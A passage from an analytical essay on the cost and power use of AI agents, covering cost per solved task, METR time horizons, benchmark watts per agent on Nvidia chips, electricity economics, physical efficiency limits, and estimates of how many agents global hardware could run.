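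Many models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and providers bill this text as output. A model with a low price per token can therefore cost more per task than one with a higher price if it reasons for longer. More reasoning generally improves results, but with diminishing returns. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern already found in experiments, in which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used. If ten times as much computing adds five percentage points, reaching the next five takes a hundred times the original amount.

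According to *AI inference costs set to soar* (Davison, 2026), the consultancy Gartner forecasts that the inference cost of each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, despite falling token prices, as companies move to more complex workflows and more expensive models. Davison doesn't give the calculation behind the forecast, so it is best read as one consultancy's opinion. The forecast also implies that the demands on each workflow will grow enormously. If the price of fixed performance kept falling 13-fold a year for two years, a fivefold higher bill would buy about 845 times as much work of the original quality.

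### Do longer tasks cost more per hour of work?

Ord measures what an agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces, because a higher bill isn't a problem if the agent does proportionately more work. He uses data from METR, an organisation that times people on tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI systems on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ord calculates the hourly cost by dividing the model's cost for a task of that length by the time horizon. If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10.

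Ord's main evidence is a METR chart of how several models' time horizons grow with spending per task. At first the horizon grows faster than spending, then more slowly, and eventually hardly at all. Ord looked for the point on each curve where an hour of work is cheapest. He also marked a saturation point, beyond which spending 10% more extends the horizon by less than 1%.

At their cheapest points, the models cost from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour for o3, compared with about $120 for human engineers. Costs were much higher near the models' limits. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour as its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly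 costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to fall further behind the time horizons in METR's headline results.

He also describes several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers few models, and he read the trend from it by eye. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older, expensive model, so their true costs may have been several times lower. o3 and GPT-5 account for much of the apparent rise.

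A reply based on METR's records of individual runs raises a more serious objection. Ord's chart shows the most a model may spend on any one task, and most tasks use far less. Raising the limit lengthens the measured horizon partly by letting the model complete a few tasks much longer than the horizon. Dividing the limit by a two-hour horizon therefore overstates the hourly cost, because it spreads the budget for a task of four hours or more over only two hours. GPT-5 needed a limit of over $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29.

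Measured this way, models complete tasks at their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not increased as horizons have grown. Even when the analysis counts only runs that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, time horizons double about every three months. These figures have their own bias, because models are more likely to succeed on tasks that happen to be cheap for their length. Benchmark tasks also have clearer goals than most office work. But the bias affects the level of costs more than the trend, and the run records are better evidence than limits read from a chart. The records suggest that the hourly cost of tasks within a model's reach isn't rising, though pushing a model towards its limit can still be very expensive, as Ord found.

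### Paying for failed attempts

An agent that fails still uses tokens, so the cost of solving a task includes the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average and has an expected cost of *a*/*p*. At $2 per attempt and a 50% success rate, each solved task costs $4 on average.

Failures often cost more than successes. An agent that is on the wrong track tends to continue until it reaches its token limit. Li and colleagues therefore separate the two costs. They write the formula for energy, but it works the same way for money:

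**cost per solved task = cost of a success + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × cost of a failure**

The table gives the result as a multiple of the cost of one successful run:

| Success rate | If a failure costs the same as a success | If a failure costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 39 |

When success is rare, raising the success rate saves far more than lowering the cost of each run. Li and colleagues cite an experiment on 269 power-supply design tasks. In one case, feedback from a simulator raised the success rate from 14% to 46%, which would cut the average number of attempts per solution from about seven to two. In another, it raised the rate from 25% to 85%, which would cut the average from four to slightly over one. Raising the token limit is less certain to save money, because it allows more runs to finish but also makes every failure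 more expensive.

*Cost-of-Pass*, a paper that applies production economics to language models, compares models with each other and with human experts by the expected cost of a correct solution. Small models were cheapest for basic calculations, but reasoning models were cheaper for complex quantitative problems, despite their higher price per token. For those complex problems, the lowest cost of a correct solution roughly halved every few months over the year the paper covers.

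Failures add proportionally more to the cost of long tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each hour of work and completes half of all two-hour tasks. It will complete only one in sixteen eight-hour tasks. Even if each attempt at the longer task costs only four times as much, a solution costs 32 times as much, because it takes an average of 16 attempts instead of two. If the work can be split into four parts and each part checked before the next begins, the cost rises only fourfold, plus the cost of the checks.

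These calculations assume that someone can tell a success from a failure, and that each attempt has the same chance of success. But some tasks are beyond a model, however many attempts it makes. Checking can also cost more than the agent. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer, a ten-minute review costs $20. If an attempt costs $1 and half of the attempts succeed, a solved task takes two attempts on average and costs $42, of which $40 is for the reviews. A tenfold fall in the price of an attempt would only reduce the total to $40.20.

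## How much power does an agent draw, and how low could it go?

In the bound's power term, P/p, p is the number of watts that one running agent uses. An agent shares its chips with many others, so testers can't measure its power directly. Instead, they load a system with as many agents as it can serve at an acceptable speed, measure the system's power, and divide by the number of agents.

### Counting agents per megawatt

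Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, launched the AA-AgentPerf benchmark for this purpose on 12 June 2026. The company recorded coding agents fixing problems in public software projects. Simulated agents replay these recordings on the system under test. Each agent sends a recorded input, waits for the reply, pauses for about as long as the tool would have taken (typically a second), and sends the next input. A session can last 200 turns. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average 27,000.

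In each speed tier, three quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must get their first token within a time limit, which is 10 seconds in the slowest tier. The testers double the number of agents until the system fails either requirement. They then keep halving the gap between the largest number that passed and the smallest that failed until they find the maximum.

NVIDIA gives these launch results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to which the third row adds the watts per agent:

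| | GB300 NVL72 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt of accelerator power | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Accelerator watts per agent | 16 | 385 |
| Who configured the system | Nvidia | Artificial Analysis |

Nvidia labels these results as 30 tokens per second and lists the speed tiers as 30, 100 and 300, but Artificial Analysis' launch article lists them as 20, 60 and 180. The results are for the slowest tier in either case, but if the true target was 20, an agent writing at 30 tokens per second would need more than 16 watts.

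The comparison also favours Nvidia's newer system because Nvidia tuned it, whereas Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration and cautions that it may have more room for improvement. But tuning is unlikely to explain a 24-fold difference. Memory probably explains much of it. At half a byte each, the model's 1.6 trillion weights need 800 gigabytes. Eight linked H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 41 gigabytes per chip for KV caches. A GB300 rack has about 20,000 gigabytes, so if one copy of the weights serves the whole rack, each chip has about 267 gigabytes left. The H200 also lacks four-bit arithmetic (SemiAnalysis, *NVIDIA H200 SXM*).

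### From the chip to the whole site

Artificial Analysis measures only the power of the GPU and its high-bandwidth memory, leaving out the servers' CPUs, the network and the cooling. Nvidia's figures imply that each GB300 chip drew about 940 watts during the test and each H200 about 540, well below their rated maximums of 1,400 and 700.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts all-in power at 2.12 kilowatts per GB300 chip, and the figure for the H200 is 1.37 kilowatts. Dividing these by the number of agents per chip gives about **37 watts per agent on the GB300 and 980 watts on the H200**. A megawatt of site capacity therefore supports about 27,000 agents on GB300s, less than half the headline number, or about 1,000 on H200s.

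These figures are the power a site must set aside, which is more than it uses on average. If the overhead shrinks in proportion when chips draw less than their maximum, average use is closer to 25 watts per agent on the GB300 and 750 on the H200. The higher figures are a better guide to how many agents a site can host, because an operator has to fit its hardware within the capacity the utility has allocated. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* also uses provisioned power for the same reason.

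The AgentX tests offer a rough check. Eight B300 chips ran 384 sessions of the same model, or 48 per chip. If a B300 needs about as much all-in power as a GB300 chip, each session needed about 44 watts.

### Larger models and faster agents

AA-AgentPerf has no newer figure comparable to the 61,400. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a revised procedure in which testers run fixed numbers of agents and plot a system's total throughput against the speed of each request. Nvidia has since submitted configurations for its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, but Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists that system with a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

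MLPerf Endpoints, the benchmark behind the Vera Rubin results in an earlier section, is the closest thing to an update. NVIDIA (2026) reports results from November for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second, including the wait for the first token. The Vera Rubin result is provisional.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
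| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Watts per request | 99 | 1,250 |

The GB300 needs 34 times as much power per request here as it needed per agent in June. The model is larger and the required speed is higher, so each chip serves only one request instead of 57. The two power figures may also be calculated differently. Nvidia describes its figures as provisioned power, but 60 kilowatts for 48 chips is 1.25 kilowatts each, below the chip's own rated maximum. At an all-in power of 2.12 kilowatts per chip, each request would need 2,120 watts.

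At very high speeds, even the newest system needs kilowatts for each user. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyses tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production Vera Rubin rack with an older model, DeepSeek R1. At 300 tokens per second for each user, the rack produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt, so a megawatt could serve about 320 users at 3,100 watts each. Raising the speed by 17%, to 350 tokens per second, increased the power per user by 59%, to almost 5,000 watts, so a megawatt could serve only about 200 users.

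The comparison between chips also depends on speed. In the same analysis, Vera Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, four times as many at around 200, and 5.4 times as many at 300, where the GB300 can barely run the model. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports a lead of up to 30 times on AgentX sessions, which NVIDIA measured with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second. An efficiency ratio between two chips therefore means little unless the model, workload and speed are given.

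### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An agent on a GB300 uses slightly less than that if we count only the accelerator's power, and nearly twice as much as the brain if we count the whole site's.

This comparison ignores how much work the agent and the brain do with their power. At 30 tokens per second, an agent writes about 1,350 words a minute, far faster than any person. The brain's 20 watts also power sight, movement and learning, and keep the brain alive during sleep. The agent's 37 watts cover running the model but exclude the energy used to train it and most of the energy used by the computers that run its tools.

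The relevant measure for replacing work is energy per finished task, which depends on power, time and success rate. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes for a job that takes a person an hour. At 37 watts, the agent uses about 6 watt-hours per attempt, while the person's brain uses 20 over the hour. If only one attempt in four succeeds, the agent uses about 25 watt-hours per finished job, more than the person's brain.

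### Energy per query and per task

The best published measurement of energy for ordinary chatbot use comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. The accelerators used 58% of this, the servers' processors and ordinary memory 25%, idle spare machines 10%, and cooling and other overheads 8%. The whole site therefore used about 1.7 times as much energy as the accelerators alone. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis' all-in power figures, which are 1.5 times the chip's rated power for the GB300 and 2 times for the H200.

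Oviedo and colleagues (2026, *Joule*) calculated a similar figure, about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to a large model. They estimate that a query needing 15 times as many tokens, which can happen with long reasoning, uses 13 times the energy, or about 4 watt-hours.

An agent drawing 37 watts uses as much energy in 23 seconds as the median Gemini prompt. At 218 requests an hour, the pace worked out earlier from AgentX's median request, each request uses about 0.17 watt-hours. A single step therefore uses roughly as much energy as a chat prompt, and the agent uses more because it takes many steps. A task of 100 steps would use about 17 watt-hours, or as much as 70 prompts. The figure for heavy coding work is probably higher, because AgentX's contexts are about five times as long as those in AA-AgentPerf.

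Laboratory measurements are much higher. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim and colleagues (2025), at the South Korean university KAIST, compared agents with single-turn queries. An agent that reviewed its failed attempts and tried again used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a single query. With a 70-billion-weight model, the energy rose from about 2.5 watt-hours to nearly 350, enough to run the 37-watt agent for more than nine hours. The ratio is more useful than the absolute figures because, as Oviedo and colleagues found, estimates from non-production systems can overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. Even a single query in this experiment used ten times as much energy as Google's median prompt.

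Splitting a task among several agents can also multiply the energy it takes. In *Where Should Agents Live?*, Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on repairing faults in a telecommunications network. With one small model, the teams used up to 23.9 times as much energy as a single agent, and with a newer one up to 4 times as much, but they did not consistently repair more faults. Sending text between the agents took less than 0.25% of the energy. The extra energy went to the receiving agent, which had to process the text and then write more of its own. Agents that work on unrelated tasks avoid this extra energy use.

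### What energy per token hides

Many comparisons of AI hardware use energy per token, which is easy to measure but treats very different tokens as equal. Fortuna and colleagues separate them with a simple formula for one request:

**energy = c_in × input tokens + c_out × output tokens**

Here c_in is the energy to process one input token and c_out the energy to write one output token. Only c_out depends much on how many requests share the chips:

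**c_out = (chip power ÷ memory bandwidth) × (bytes of weights ÷ batch size + bytes of KV cache)**

Batching therefore saves energy as well as chip time. Fortuna and colleagues cite H100 measurements in which energy per reply fell by a factor of about 3.5 when the batch size grew from 4 to 64.

Cached input makes a count of all tokens especially misleading. In SemiAnalysis' AgentX tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a GB300 chip handled 67,911 tokens per second, with each user receiving 78. On fixed requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, at a similar speed, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · GPU 对比* reports only 7,976. With all-in power of 2.12 kilowatts, the two loads compare as follows:

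| | Coding agents | Fixed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip | 67,911 | 7,976 |
| Input tokens per output token | 320 | 8 |
| Joules per token, all tokens | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Joules per output token | 10 | 2.4 |

The agents seem to need about a ninth as much energy per token when every token is counted, but they need four times as much when only the model's output is counted. Cached input adds to the token count but uses little energy. The last row is approximate, because it applies the ratio in AgentX's median request to the whole load, and the two tests used different versions of the model and software.

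Long contexts and a higher speed can raise an agent's power about 20-fold from the 37 watts on the same chip. If the chip writes about 210 output tokens per second in total and each user receives 78, fewer than three agents are writing at any moment, and each needs nearly 800 watts while it writes.

Long reasoning increases both the energy use and the cost of an answer. Fortuna and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reasoning model wrote 6,780 tokens while its ordinary counterpart wrote 378. Such reasoning models were also sometimes less accurate.

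### Electricity is cheap for those who can get it

A GB300 chip that runs all year at its all-in power uses about 18,600 kilowatt-hours. That electricity costs about $1,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an assumed price close to what large industrial customers pay in the United States. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning the chip costs a large cloud company $2.31 an hour, or about $20,200 a year, including electricity. Electricity is therefore about 7% of the total. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would be about 17%.

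Nvidia has put energy at 40% of a data centre's operating expenses, which is compatible with these numbers because operating expenses exclude the purchase of chips and buildings. If the GB300's 17 cents of electricity an hour is 40% of its operating expenses, those expenses come to 42 cents, or 18% of the $2.31. The other 82% pays for the hardware and the building.

A shortage of electricity costs an operator much more than a high price does. Doubling the price raises the cost of running an agent by only 7%. If a site can power only nine tenths of its chips, the operator still pays for the idle ones, so the cost per running agent rises by about 10%. Electricity would have to become 2.4 times as expensive to have the same effect.

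Operators can also afford to pay a lot for extra power. At the retail rent of $5 an hour that SemiAnalysis lists for a GB300 chip, the owner could pay about $1.35 per kilowatt-hour, 17 times the assumed price, before losing money. In practice, some of the difference goes on sales, support and unrented hours, but plenty remains for gas turbines or an expensive site. SemiAnalysis' *Thermal design power* describes power as the binding constraint on AI construction, ahead of capital in many markets. The cost figures fit that view, since buyers for whom electricity is a small expense will keep buying it until the supply runs out. They don't show that power is always scarcer than chips, because that depends on how fast utilities can connect new sites.

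The price of electricity matters more for old hardware. An agent on a GB300 costs about 4 cents an hour to run, including electricity, based on SemiAnalysis' figure for ownership cost. On an H200, the electricity alone costs nearly 8 cents an hour, based on the June results. An owner who has already paid for H200s would still lose money running this model on them if competitors with GB300s charged only enough to cover their costs. Where power is scarce, the owner has an even stronger reason to retire the old chips and use their power for new ones.

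### How far chips are from the physical minimum

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived a lower limit on the energy of computing in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961). Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The smallest possible amount is

**E = k × T × ln 2**

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

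Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. At its rated speed, a GB300 performs 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second on 1,400 watts, or 9 × 10^-14 joules per operation. At the bound, that energy could erase more than 30 million bits, but an operation on four-bit numbers discards only a handful. The bound therefore has no practical effect on the number of agents now. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 30 tokens per second takes about 3 trillion operations per second. If each operation erased ten bits, the minimum power would be about a ten-millionth of a watt.

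Conventional chips will run into other limits long before they reach Landauer's minimum. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient the standard technology can become by adding up the energy used to switch transistors, the energy used to charge the wires between them, and the energy lost to current leaking through transistors that are off. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. Even at that limit, an operation would use about 70,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

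The GB300's rating works out at 1.1 × 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves a factor of about 440. The remaining gap looks larger than in 2023 only because of the baseline. Chips of the H100's generation had no four-bit mode, so the 200-fold figure must rest on a conversion from higher precision. Direct comparisons show how the progress since then came about:

| Rated operations per joule | H200 | GB300 | Improvement |
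|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 1.3-fold |
| 8-bit | 2.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3-fold |
| Lowest precision available | 2.8 trillion (8-bit) | 10.7 trillion (4-bit) | 3.8-fold |

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 from 2022, so the table covers about three years of development. Most of the gain came from storing each number in fewer bits, and chip designers are already down to four, so they can't halve the count many more times. If efficiency kept rising 3.8-fold every three years, chips would reach the estimated limit in about 14 years, but it would take about 80 years at the rate for a fixed precision.

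Power per agent has fallen much faster than these ratings suggest, by a factor of 24 between the H200 and the GB300 in AA-AgentPerf. Most of that came from fitting more agents onto each chip, and it could fall further. At the GB300's rated efficiency, the arithmetic for writing 30 tokens per second would take about 0.3 watts in four-bit form or 0.8 watts in eight-bit form, compared with the 16 watts the accelerators used. The rest goes on processing new input, reading memory and keeping partly idle chips switched on. Memory is harder to improve. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Networking-Aware Energy Efficiency in Agentic AI Inference*, put one access to off-chip memory at about 640 trillionths of a joule, orders of magnitude more than an arithmetic operation. A 440-fold improvement in every part of the system would bring the 37-watt agent below a tenth of a watt, but improving only the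 arithmetic would hardly change its power.

Reversible computing could in principle go below Landauer's bound, which applies only to erasing information. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Charles Bennett showed that a machine can carry out any computation without erasing anything. It records each intermediate result, copies the final answer, and then runs the computation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. This takes extra steps and memory.

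A reversible circuit also has to move its electric charge slowly to recover most of the energy instead of losing it as heat. In an ideal circuit, the energy lost per operation falls in proportion to the speed. Running ten times slower cuts the loss to a tenth, but the operator needs ten times as many circuits for the same output. Electricity today costs 7% as much as the chip, so slowing down this much would save less than 7% of the original cost and multiply the rest by ten. It would make sense only if circuits became very cheap compared with power.

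### If agents used all the world's electricity

The world generates a little over 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3.5 terawatts. Dividing this by the power per agent gives an upper bound for present technology:

| All-in power per agent | Share of world electricity | Concurrent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 37 watts | 100% | 96 billion |
| 37 watts | 1% | 960 million |
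| 1,000 watts | 100% | 3.5 billion |
| 1,000 watts | 1% | 35 million |

The June 2026 agent draws 37 watts running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 chips at Nvidia's stated 30 tokens per second. An agent needs about 1,000 watts on an H200, or on newer chips if its model is larger or it has to write faster. The world's electricity could run about twelve agents per person at 37 watts each, but fewer than one for every two people at 1,000 watts.

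Using all of this electricity at 37 watts per agent would take about 1.7 billion GB300 chips, roughly 500 times the number of GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

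## How many agents could the world's hardware run?

Chipmakers are far from producing 1.7 billion GB300s. Li and Bye estimate how many AI chips the industry could produce from 2025 through 2027, and how many agents those chips could run. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they convert projected memory shipments into an equivalent number of GB300s. They then multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once, assuming that each agent runs continuously.

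The number of agents depends mostly on which model they run. Stewart estimates about 30 to 170 million concurrent agents for frontier models, the most capable ones on sale. Of the five models in the estimate, Claude Fable 5 has the lowest total, at 30 to 60 million, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest, at 1.9 billion. These totals assume that today's models run on future chips, and that every chip is installed and running agents.

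### Working back to the number of chips

Li and Bye's article doesn't state the number of chips, but its DeepSeek total of 1.9 billion agents allows a rough estimate. In AA-AgentPerf, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents on that model, so the total would require 33 million chips. In the AgentX tests, each B300 ran about 48 sessions, which gives 40 million. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the projected shipments were probably about 9.5 to 11.4 billion gigabytes.

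A forecast of chip sales suggests this is plausible. In *科技行业：2027年AI增长能见度上升*, a report from the broker BOCOM International, 王 (2026) expects Nvidia to ship 24 million GPUs in the two years to January 2028, and all makers together to ship 34.5 million accelerators in 2027 alone. Many of those 34.5 million, though, are smaller than a GB300.

The number of agents per chip is less certain, because it depends on how long their contexts are. Inputs in AA-AgentPerf average 27,000 tokens. In real coding sessions on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median is 88,000 tokens and one request in ten exceeds 272,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. The B300 server described earlier had room for about 5.4 million cached tokens per chip, enough for 61 agents at the median length but only 20 at 272,000 tokens. If every agent had a 272,000-token context, the same 33 to 40 million chips would run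 660 to 790 million agents instead of 1.9 billion.

Converting by memory also ignores large differences in how many agents chips can run with the same amount of memory. An H200 has about half the memory of a GB300 but ran only a fortieth as many agents in AA-AgentPerf. AMD's MI355X has as much memory as a GB300, but in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens cost $0.049 on the MI355X and $0.006 on the GB300 at the lowest of three speeds. Because the AMD chip also costs less per hour, these figures imply that the GB300 produced about 13 times as many tokens per hour. Better software may narrow that gap, but memory in chips from makers other than Nvidia could support far fewer agents than the estimate implies.

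Some of the chips will also arrive late. Building memory into finished accelerators takes time, and Epoch AI adjusts for this lag when it matches memory supply to chip sales. Li and Bye add that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware further.

### Estimating agents per chip for closed models

Anyone with a suitable rack can load DeepSeek-V4-Pro and count how many agents the rack serves. For Claude Fable 5, people outside Anthropic have to infer the number from indirect evidence because they can't load the model themselves.

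One approach is to estimate the model's size. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that OpenAI's GPT-5 activates 50 to 300 billion weights, and therefore needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. The estimated number of agents therefore also varies sixfold. Knowing the model's exact size would still not be enough to calculate this number, because the memory each agent needs also depends on how the model stores its context.

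Prices are a weaker guide to how many agents each chip can run. If Li and Bye's example of what the agents could earn refers to Claude Fable 5, it works out at about $50 per agent-hour at list prices. Based on their totals and the 33 million chips worked out above, owning the hardware would cost $1.30 to $2.60 per agent-hour. Treating the list price as the hardware cost would therefore underestimate the number of agents per chip by a factor of 20 to 40. Speed is ambiguous too, since a provider can make a large model faster by serving fewer users at once.

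Li and Bye give only totals for the closed models. Dividing those totals by 33 million chips gives 0.9 to 5.2 frontier agents per GB300, and 0.9 to 1.8 for Claude Fable 5.

### Gigawatts, and watts per frontier agent

The number of chips also gives the power they need. The table starts from each of the two benchmarks and uses SemiAnalysis' all-in figure of 2.12 kilowatts per GB300:

| | Based on AA-AgentPerf | Based on AgentX |
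|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek agents per chip | 57.5 | 48 |
| Chips needed for 1.9 billion agents | 33 million | 40 million |
| All-in power | 70 GW | 84 GW |
| Watts per agent, with 170 million frontier agents | 410 | 490 |
| Watts per agent, with 30 million frontier agents | 2,300 | 2,800 |

A frontier agent therefore needs roughly 400 to 2,800 watts, with about 1,000 watts in the middle. An agent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 37 to 44 watts. Most of the uncertainty comes from Li and Bye's nearly sixfold range for frontier models. The choice of benchmark changes the result by only a fifth.

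The estimate of power per chip may be too high. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, measures hardware in H100-equivalents, units with the arithmetic speed of one H100. It allows 750 watts for each unit produced in 2025 and 550 watts for each unit produced in 2027. A chip of the GB300's generation counts as 2.5 units, so it would draw 1.9 kilowatts at the 2025 rate and 1.4 kilowatts at the 2027 rate. Using 1.4 kilowatts would cut the total power to between 45 and 55 gigawatts, and the power per agent by about a third. Dean forecasts 62 gigawatts for all AI data centres in 2027.

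Newer chips could lower the power per agent further. Much of the hardware shipped in 2027 will be Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which has a roughly twofold advantage per megawatt at moderate speeds. If the estimate counts a Vera Rubin chip as one GB300 because their memory is similar, it understates how many agents the chip can run. The estimate doesn't address whether the world can supply this much power by then.

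### Earlier estimates

Earlier estimates mostly divided the available arithmetic by the arithmetic that one copy of a model needs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made such a calculation for GPT-4 in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, followed in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. They and later writers were counting different things:

| Estimate | Hardware | Result | Most influential assumption |
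|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | The chips that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 copies | Arithmetic is the only limit |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A leading company's chips when it reaches human-level AI | Perhaps 100 million human-equivalents | Cost per token stays flat |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million human-equivalents | Tokens needed to do a person's work |
| Dean, 2025 | 6% of the leading company's chips at the end of 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | Large gains in efficiency |
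| Li and Bye, 2026 | All AI memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 30–170 million frontier agents | The choice of model |

Davidson assumed that GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 operations to train over 115 days, so its chips performed about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. He put the model at 500 billion weights, or 10^12 operations per token. The chips could then write 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Since training takes about six operations per weight for each token and inference about two, the calculation simplifies to

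**copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)**

Model size doesn't affect the number of copies, because it raises the computing needed to train the model and to run each copy in the same proportion. A developer that trains a larger model on ten times as much text in the same time therefore has enough chips to run ten times as many copies. On this basis, Davidson expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

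The formula ignores context length, which now makes a large difference. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply that 3 million tokens per second takes about 7 average racks with 8,000 tokens of input, but almost 290 with 128,000. Davidson's method is also very sensitive to assumptions about future systems. In his longer report on AI progress, he supposed that the world could spend 10^36 operations a year running agents that each need 10^16 operations per second, which gives 3 trillion agents.

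Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost of a token stays roughly constant as models improve, because better algorithms make up for the models' larger size. The number of copies then grows in proportion to the hardware. Zhu's price data partly supports this assumption, since new models have tended to launch at about the price of the weaker ones they replace. But agents now use many more tokens per task. If each unit of work took ten times as much computing, his estimate of 100 million would fall to 10 million.

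Brain-based estimates use a guess at how many operations per second a brain performs in place of the computing a model needs. Karnofsky used 10^14, while Epoch AI uses 10^15 in a comparison. At their rated four-bit speed, 33 million GB300s could match 5 billion brains using the first figure or 500 million using the second. Neither estimate depends on how much computing a real model uses, so this method is the least informative now that testers can measure agents directly.

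Measurements of real chips remove the need for that guess. Epoch AI's totals imply that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 570 million instances of Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of input, or 14 million with 128,000, at 35 tokens per second each. At the rates implied by Li and Bye's totals, the same chips could run 3 million to 18 million frontier agents. Existing hardware could therefore run far more than Davidson's 300,000 copies, and of models much more capable than GPT-4.

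Dean's forecast involves about as much hardware as Li and Bye's. Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, while Li and Bye's 33 to 40 million GB300s would add 83 to 100 million H100-equivalents to what existed before 2025. Dean expects the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year. That looks cautious, since Emberson finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

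The speed in Dean's forecast, 500 words (about 670 tokens) per second for each copy, is much harder to achieve. A million copies would share 6% of a company's 10 gigawatts, or 600 watts each. In CoreWeave's Vera Rubin tests, an older model needed almost 5,000 watts per user at about half the forecast speed. Dean relies on more efficient algorithms and specialised inference chips to make up the difference.

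### From agents to human workers

Li and Bye convert agents into an equivalent number of workers by comparing hours worked. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 full-time workers. On this basis, the frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 720 million people, and 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would work as many as 8 billion people. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

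An hour of an agent's time may produce more or less than an hour of a person's, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI depends heavily on how the two are compared. GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or some 30,000 tokens an hour, so that output equals the thinking of 80 million people over an eight-hour day. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which reduces the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain would give only about 100,000.

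The same conversions can be applied to Li and Bye's frontier agents. At 35 tokens per second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour:

| Basis of comparison | Human hours per agent-hour | Workers per agent | Workers matched by 30–170 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 4.2 | 140–720 million |
| Tokens | 4.2 | 17.6 | 530 million–3 billion |
| Finished software tasks | 0.13–1.3 | 0.5–5.3 | 16–900 million |

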